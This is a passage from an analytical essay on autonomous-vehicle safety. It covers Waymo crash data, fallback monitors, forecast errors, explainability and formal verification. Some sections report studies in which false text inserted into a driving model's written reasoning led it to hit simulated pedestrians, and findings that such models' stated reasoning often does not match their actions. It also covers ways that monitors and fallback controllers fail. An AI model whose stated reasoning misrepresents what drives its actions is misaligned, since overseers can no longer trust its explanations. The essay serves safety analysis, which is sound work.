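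There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's recent fleet has injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of street, but this evidence does not show that the cars are safe in every situation. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. If one mile in a thousand were on flooded roads and the injury crash rate there were 100 times as high, the overall rate would rise to about 0.74, still 80% below the benchmark.

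Results vary by place and conditions. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated vehicles were less likely to have accidents than human-driven ones in most conditions, but had them 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk. That study also included cars with driver assistance, so its figures don't describe Waymo's fleet.

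A good safety record in each condition would answer this objection, but rare conditions take a long time to test. Waymo's human benchmark implies that human drivers have about 0.34 crashes that injure a pedestrian per million miles, so showing that Waymo does better would take about 9 million miles without such a crash. If 1% of Waymo's miles were near schools at closing time, it would have driven only 2.7 million such miles in its whole history. The human crash rate near schools may also differ from the average.

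Changes to the software or the roads create a similar problem because the calculation assumes a constant crash rate. Suppose a new release has driven 10 million miles without a fatal crash. Those miles alone can rule out only fatal crash rates above 30 per 100 million miles, which is more than 20 times the human rate. Counting miles driven by earlier releases requires an argument that the update did not make the car more dangerous. Waymo combines releases in its analysis and relies on separate tests to approve each new one.

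Applying the safety evidence to new roads requires a similar argument. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it is not evidence about the closed freeway lanes that led to the November recall. The benchmark also includes little driving in snow, because hardly any falls in the cities where Waymo operates.

An operator can therefore know that average risk is low without knowing which trips will fail, so the second premise is too strong as a general rule. It is more plausible when the operator has to approve a new road, condition or software release, because the existing record may not apply. Waymo decided to keep its cars away from flooded roads after a failure that its overall crash rate had not revealed.

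### A simple fallback controller

Another objection is that engineers can tolerate unpredictable forecasts if a simpler controller can take over. In the usual design, a complex planner proposes a command, and a monitor checks whether the simpler controller could still bring the car to safety after that command. If so, the car carries out the command; otherwise, the simpler controller takes over. *Towards Safe World Models* calls one version of this check model predictive shielding.

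A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can stop the car from there without a collision. If the car starts in a recoverable state and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state, a safe stop is always available. This guarantee holds even if the planner uses a very inaccurate world model or chooses commands at random.

At the parked van, the fallback can be ordinary braking. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $\tau$ the delay before it brakes, $b$ its deceleration and $d$ its distance from a pedestrian who comes into view. The car stops in time if

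$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \leq d$$

With a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a distance of 6 metres, the highest safe speed is 6 m/s, or about 13 mph. The monitor can enforce this limit at every van tall enough to hide someone, without estimating the chance that a pedestrian will step out.

But the monitor does need an accurate estimate of how well the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at 3 m/s², it needs 9 metres to stop from 6 m/s, so a monitor that assumes a dry road would allow it to hit someone 6 metres away. The monitor must also account for the possibility that the van is hiding a person, and for how quickly the sensors, brakes and its own calculations respond.

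Engineers must also decide how close to the car a pedestrian might appear. If they assume 2 metres instead of 6, the speed limit on a dry road falls to 2.7 m/s. No moving car could avoid someone who steps out directly in front of the bumper, so the guarantee has to exclude some cases. Stopping may be the wrong fallback in a freeway lane, where the car behind might not be able to stop.

*Towards Safe World Models* adds that a correct warning can come too late for recovery. It describes an experiment in which a world model detected unexpected forces on a small drone by comparing its predictions with what happened. The experiment did not show that the drone could then switch controllers and recover.

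The review also warns that a fallback can fail together with the planner if both use the same faulty camera or latent. For example, a monitor that switches to the fallback only when the world model predicts a collision will not switch if the model misses the pedestrian. The stopping-distance rule avoids this weakness because it assumes that someone may be behind the van.

If engineers can predict when a fallback will work, they don't need to predict when the world model will fail. Predicting the fallback is often easier, because braking depends on fewer variables than a video forecast does. Safe operation still depends on the vehicle as a whole being predictable, but it doesn't require a predictable world model.

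### From a bad forecast to a collision

The car that passes every tall van at 6 m/s also shows that safety does not require accurate forecasts. It can stop in time even if its model always predicts "nobody", as long as its assumptions about braking and distance hold. However, covering 20 metres at 6 m/s instead of 11 m/s takes about 1.5 seconds longer, or about a minute over 40 vans. A better forecaster could save some of that time by identifying places where nobody can be hidden.

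Accurate forecasts are not enough for safe operation either. *Towards Safe World Models* divides the path from a prediction to its consequences into six stages, which the table applies to the van.

| Stage | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The training clips contain almost nobody stepping into the road |
| State and memory | The camera records someone walking behind the van, but the latent loses them |
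| Dynamics and imagination | The rollout shows an empty street |
| Evaluation and planning | The planner penalizes delay but not passing close to a pedestrian |
| Action and control | The brakes respond too late |
| Feedback and update | The training log records the wrong action |

The review attributes a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. If the forecast showed a pedestrian and the planner ignored them, a more accurate forecast would not have helped. Investigators can't tell from a collision alone which stage failed, so they need records of the forecast, the rejected plans, the chosen command and what the car did.

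A fallback can cause the fault in the last row. Suppose the planner proposes passing the van at 11 m/s, but the monitor slows the car to 6 m/s, and a pedestrian steps out and is not hit. If the log pairs the proposed speed with that outcome, the next model may learn that passing at 11 m/s is safe. To prevent this, the log must record the action the car took, or the model must also represent the monitor's intervention.

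To separate harmful forecast errors from harmless ones, the review calls an error decision-critical if it changes a fact that matters for safety. With $z$ as the present latent and $\mathcal{A}$ as the candidate plans, let $G(M,z,\mathcal{A})$ list such facts according to model $M$, including which plans are feasible, which are safest and which one the planner selects. Comparing a reference model $M$ with another model $M'$ gives

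$$\text{DCE} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G(M,z,\mathcal{A}) \neq G(M',z,\mathcal{A})\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A change in the van's predicted colour scores 0, while a change that makes the planner continue instead of brake scores 1. If the list includes the predicted safety margin, engineers must set a tolerance, or a difference of one millimetre would count. The score also depends on the reference model, so if both models miss the pedestrian, it can be 0 even though the car is about to hit them.

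Evaluations therefore still need to measure actual driving outcomes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that displacement errors often do not show whether driving software avoids collisions or can recover from its own mistakes.

*Towards Safe World Models* draws on 163 works but finds few that trace the whole path from a prediction to its consequence. There is good evidence for individual steps, such as planners exploiting optimistic errors, but much less on how often those errors cause harm in real vehicles. The objection shows that low forecast error is a poor safety requirement by itself. It doesn't refute the argument from failure predictability, because the slow car is safe only where engineers can predict that it will stop in time.

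### Whether other people can foresee the car's behaviour

A car can also be dangerous because other people misjudge what it will do. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the one in front brakes suddenly. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds, the gap between the cars must be at least 15 metres to avoid a collision. If that driver expected the braking and reacts in 0.75 seconds, 7.5 metres is enough. Making an automated car's behaviour easier to predict can therefore prevent crashes even when the car's own forecasts stay the same.

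In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalized the distinction between predictable and legible motion. Predictability depends on $P(\text{motion}\mid\text{goal})$ and legibility on $P(\text{goal}\mid\text{motion})$.

Suppose a cyclist behind the car thinks it equally likely to pass the van or to park behind it. Thirty metres before the van, 30% of cars that will pass have already moved out, compared with 2% of cars that will park. If the car moves out, the cyclist can infer a 94% chance that it will pass:

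$$\frac{0.5\times 0.30}{0.5\times 0.30 + 0.5\times 0.02} \approx 0.94$$

If the car stays in line, the chance is 42%. Of the cars that will pass, 70% stay in line, so this is the more predictable motion, but it leaves the cyclist unsure what the car will do. Moving out early is less predictable but much more legible.

Crash records give only indirect evidence of how well people anticipate automated cars. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's own. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two were equally common.

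Being hit from behind makes up a larger share of crashes for Waymo's cars mainly because they so rarely hit anyone else. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars hit a vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. These rates explain the larger share better than the idea that automated cars surprise the drivers behind them.

Unexpected braking could still cause some of the remaining crashes. Jang found that automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones, and sees no evidence that their driving style made them more likely to be hit. However, a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it, so this result doesn't rule out unexpected braking as a cause. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, automated vehicles were stationary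 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven ones. Other drivers may not have expected them to stop there, or the automated vehicles may have stopped because they detected the danger. Deciding between these explanations would require data on what the other drivers expected, which crash reports don't contain.

A car can behave unpredictably even if its world model is predictable, because the planner can turn a small difference between forecasts into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the car brakes hard whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 10%. If a well-calibrated model gives 9.9% at one van and 10.1% at the next, the car drives past the first and brakes hard at the second, although the two vans look the same to the driver following it. A fallback controller can also surprise that driver when it suddenly takes over.

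Slowing gradually to 6 m/s before every tall van would not require a world model. It would also be easier for other drivers to anticipate, since they could learn the pattern after seeing it a few times.

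## Does safe operation depend on explainability?

A car's behavior can be easy to explain but hard to predict. Slowing before every tall van is easy to explain and predict. Now suppose an engineer writes a rule that makes a car brake whenever its camera detects a person in its path. The rule correctly explains why the car brakes each time, but nobody can predict at which van it will brake, because nobody knows where someone will step out.

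*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, an effect that an engineer could predict with some confidence but that nobody has explained. The effect appears in ORION, an experimental driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In a simulator, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, and ORION planned a shorter path in 90.4% of steps. They attribute this to patterns from training that look arbitrary without the training data.

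Explanations might help engineers find faults before release, prove that a car cannot do certain things, help people supervise a car on the road, or help investigators assign responsibility after a crash. Each of these purposes needs a different kind of explanation.

### Testing without understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible theories about how a treatment works have also misled doctors. London therefore recommends that developers demonstrate a system's accuracy on a specific task and that regulators restrict its use to that task.

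Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the concept is unclear and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as checking that a system is right or that it doesn't discriminate. If they can check another way, they may not need interpretability. On this view, a regulator could approve a car with a world model that nobody understands, provided the car passes the right tests.

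Unlike a drug, though, a car gets new software after testing, and the traffic around it changes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a record of safe miles may no longer apply if human drivers get used to automated cars and drive more aggressively around them.

Understanding how the car works can show engineers which changes in conditions matter. If they know that it recognizes closed lanes only by their cones, they can expect trouble where police close a lane with flares. A test with flares would reveal the same weakness, but only if somebody thought to run it. London's restriction to tested tasks reduces the need to anticipate such changes but doesn't remove it, because no list of tested conditions covers everything that might change.

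### Finding faults before release

One of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments shows how a model's explanation can help researchers find a fault. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, kept getting stuck on an empty residential road in simulation and did not finish the route in any of four trials. Its written reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with text telling the model to accelerate, it completed the route every time, which confirmed that the reasoning had been keeping the car from finishing.

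ORION's text would have been a worse guide. When ORION was close to a red light and its text mentioned the light, the text gave the right colour only 54% of the time. Correcting those statements would probably have done little to fix the driving, because ORION's path hardly depended on what the text meant. A passage that made ORION slow down reduced its planned distance by an average of 0.437 metres, and the same passage with its words shuffled reduced it by 0.429 metres.

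Asking a model questions about the scene is also a doubtful way to screen for bad driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what was affecting the car, what would happen if something in the scene changed, and what was irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%, and four models did worse than guessing. Accuracy on the questions correlated only weakly (−0.1) with error in the predicted path, and the model with the most accurate paths ranked seventh on the questions. With 13 models, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

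Peper and colleagues expect physically meaningful latents to make world models easier to debug, since engineers could compare them with real physics. This is plausible, because the comparison can show whether the encoder or the predictor is at fault, as in the braking example earlier. However, their experiments measured forecast error, not how many faults engineers found. A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same faulty models and test results, but give only one group the explanations.

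### Proving what a car cannot do

Testing covers only a few of the situations a car could meet. Reachability analysis computes every state the car could enter from a given set of starting states, or a larger set that is certain to contain them all. If none of these states is dangerous, the car is safe as long as the model's assumptions hold.

Suppose a car must pass the van at no more than 6 m/s. It approaches at between 10 and 11 m/s, starts braking between 11.5 and 13.5 metres before the van, and slows at between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s². If $v_0$ is its initial speed, $b$ its deceleration and $d$ the distance over which it brakes, its speed at the van is

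$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2bd}$$

or zero if it has already stopped. In the middle of these ranges, the car passes at a comfortable 3.2 m/s. The highest reachable speed comes from the fastest approach, the weakest braking and the latest start:

$$\sqrt{11^2 - 2\times 3.5\times 11.5} \approx 6.4 \text{ m/s}$$

The car can therefore break the limit. If all values in the ranges are equally likely, it does so on about one approach in 470, so a set of 100 random tests would miss the fault about 80% of the time.

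The calculation works because its states are in metres and metres per second. The same analysis of an ordinary world model would give a region of latent space, and nobody could tell whether that region included a collision. Peper and colleagues therefore argue that reachability analysis of a world model gives no physical guarantees unless the model's latents have physical meaning. Even then, errors in reading the latents weaken the guarantee. For example, if the highest speed read from them is 5.8 m/s but the reading can be off by 0.5 m/s, the car might pass the van at 6.3 m/s.

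In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) analysed a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to generate the images that the camera might record at each position, then joined it to the controller. The combined network took a few numbers as input instead of the 128 pixels of a heavily downsampled camera image, so existing tools could prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it does not cover glare if that network never generates it.

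A proof of this kind requires interpretable inputs and states, but it doesn't require explanations of individual actions, such as why the controller output a particular steering angle.

### A world model that people can audit

Dalrymple and colleagues extend this approach to AI in general. They propose to combine a world model, a precise specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves or estimates how reliably the AI will meet that specification. Their "world model" is any mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, so engineers may write it by hand. The AI itself can remain uninterpretable, but they want people to be able to understand and audit the world model, because the proof holds only for the world it describes.

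"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide. Most video models are learned black-box simulators, which reach only level 1. At level 3, human experts fully audit a probabilistic model of causes and effects.

People are the hardest part of a street to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a readable model of human behaviour may be less accurate. They suggest listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. In the van example, this is the stopping-distance rule described earlier.

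An obvious objection is that the real world is too complicated or chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The reply is sound, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. At ten steps a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps. Even if the model is wrong only once in a million steps, this guarantees only a 96.5% chance that the proof holds for the whole hour, which is far less reassuring than an accident record like Waymo's. The guarantee is stronger over shorter periods. At the same error rate, a proof covering a three-second stop holds with a probability of at least 99.997%.

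In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone will soon obtain strong proofs about events in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021 with formally verified software. One analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk. He argues that engineers can likewise verify properties of the models on board a self-driving car but cannot prove that the car won't crash.

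In a comment published with the essay, a reader objects that some of the proposals are narrower than Dickson suggests. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens is much easier than proving that any DNA it makes is harmless. Similarly, proving that a car will never pass a tall van above 6 m/s is easier than proving that it will never hit anyone.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that even with a proof, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least explicit. An engineer who reads the braking model above can see that it assumes a deceleration of at least 3.5 m/s², but has to take measurements to find out whether a wet road allows that much. Engineers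 can therefore learn from an audit what to measure, which is a good reason to require one for the model used in a proof, but not for every learned model in the car.

### Does the stated reasoning steer the car?

Explanations can also be plausible but false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the action. The most direct tests of faithfulness use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images into written reasoning and a path. These models don't output a forecast, so the results apply to world models only by analogy.

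The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some of these models compute the text and the path from the same visual features, but the path does not depend on the text. The text may therefore be a justification of the action after the fact.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV. They kept the images the same, changed the model's written reasoning and measured how far the model's driving path moved. They deleted the reasoning in some runs and changed the stated decision in others, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase to remove the effect of rewording.

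The table gives these effects as percentages of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. For changed decisions, it shows the most effective of three methods. The last column shows how often the original path ended on the side stated in the original text.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision changed | Path matches stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
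| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 4% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but changing the decision stated in the text affects the path less than deleting the text does. The text and path may match because both follow from the images and driving instructions the model receives. Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to changed decisions, yet its paths match its stated direction less than half the time. Some of those mismatches may come from how direction is measured, since a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right of where it started.

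Changing Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, which is fair compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. But on a narrow street, a 2.1-metre difference could determine whether a car hits someone.

They also erased objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, and ran the models again. The new text never described the erased object as present, so the text did change with the scene. But in some cases the new path did not follow the manoeuvre described in the new text.

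Nguyen and colleagues found a much stronger effect in Alpamayo 1.5. When they repeatedly inserted text about a car ahead while the model drove on an empty simulated road, the car it was driving travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. They then added an obstacle and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

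Chembu and colleagues gave the same model contradictory reasons for one real street scene, and its path did not change. The three results may be compatible. Alpamayo trained on real driving, so it probably perceives simulated images less well and relies more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. But a single real scene cannot show that the text never affects the path.

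Developers can train models to follow their stated reasoning more faithfully. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) reports that further training improved faithfulness by 4% over one standard training method and by 18% over another, while driving performance remained competitive. But the crashes in the simulator show the risk of this training, because a car that follows its stated reasoning will also follow it when it is false.

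*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking during driving whether the model's written reasoning matches its planned path. This could catch a path that goes right when the written direction is "left", but not one that runs into a pedestrian when the road is wrongly described as clear, because that path is consistent with the description.

### Supervising a moving car

A supervisor needs an explanation that is correct and arrives in time. Someone reading at 240 words a minute takes 2.5 seconds to read ten words, and a car moving at 10 m/s travels 25 metres in that time. Written explanations are therefore of little use for preventing an imminent collision, though they might help a remote operator whose car has stopped and is waiting for advice.

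Experiments with people give mixed results. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested 64 people in a simulator of a partly automated car. People drove poorly when the car announced only what it was doing, such as braking, and better when it gave only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when it gave both, but this also caused more negative feelings. The study did not measure whether people noticed the car's mistakes.

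In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) measured error detection, though with apartment prices instead of driving. Across experiments with 3,800 people, those who saw a simple, fully visible model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

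Passengers may also judge a car's driving by its explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated rides and found that errors in the explanations lowered their ratings of the car's driving ability, although the driving was identical. Fluent explanations might likewise make people trust a car that drives badly. None of these studies shows whether an explanation helps a supervisor catch a dangerous manoeuvre in time.

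World models add another risk because their explanations can be realistic videos. A supervisor who watches a sharp forecast of an empty street may stop looking for pedestrians. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when it is wrong. It argues that better interpretability alone cannot fix the problem, which comes from how people use explanations and not from how accurate the model is.

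The roadmap instead recommends showing uncertainty on screen, for instance by marking rollouts that depart from the conditions under which developers validated the model. These marks give the supervisor a reason to look again, but only if they appear where the forecast is likely to be wrong. The confidence maps described earlier were only weakly related to errors, and a supervisor who learns to trust unmarked forecasts could miss the same pedestrian.

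### Working out who was responsible

The roadmap also calls explainability essential for deciding who is accountable, but it offers no evidence from accidents. Regulators can hold a company accountable with much less explanation. Waymo had to recall its cars because of a problem with flooded roads, even though it left the cause field in its filing blank.

Investigators can also study why a car acted as it did by experimenting on its software. They could erase the pedestrian from the recorded footage and rerun the same version of the software, much as Manalu and colleagues did with trucks. If the planned path stays the same, the software probably wasn't responding to the pedestrian. This test requires good records and careful editing, since a poor edit could itself change the path, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret the latents. It supports Krishnan's view that people can often achieve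 the goals of interpretability by other means.

Such a test cannot show whether the developer should have known about the fault. For that, investigators need the developer's test results, earlier incident reports and reasons for releasing the software. The model's written reasoning is poor evidence on either question until someone has tested its faithfulness. An investigator who used Alpamayo-1.5's text to work out whether it had planned to go left or right would have been correct slightly less often than by chance.
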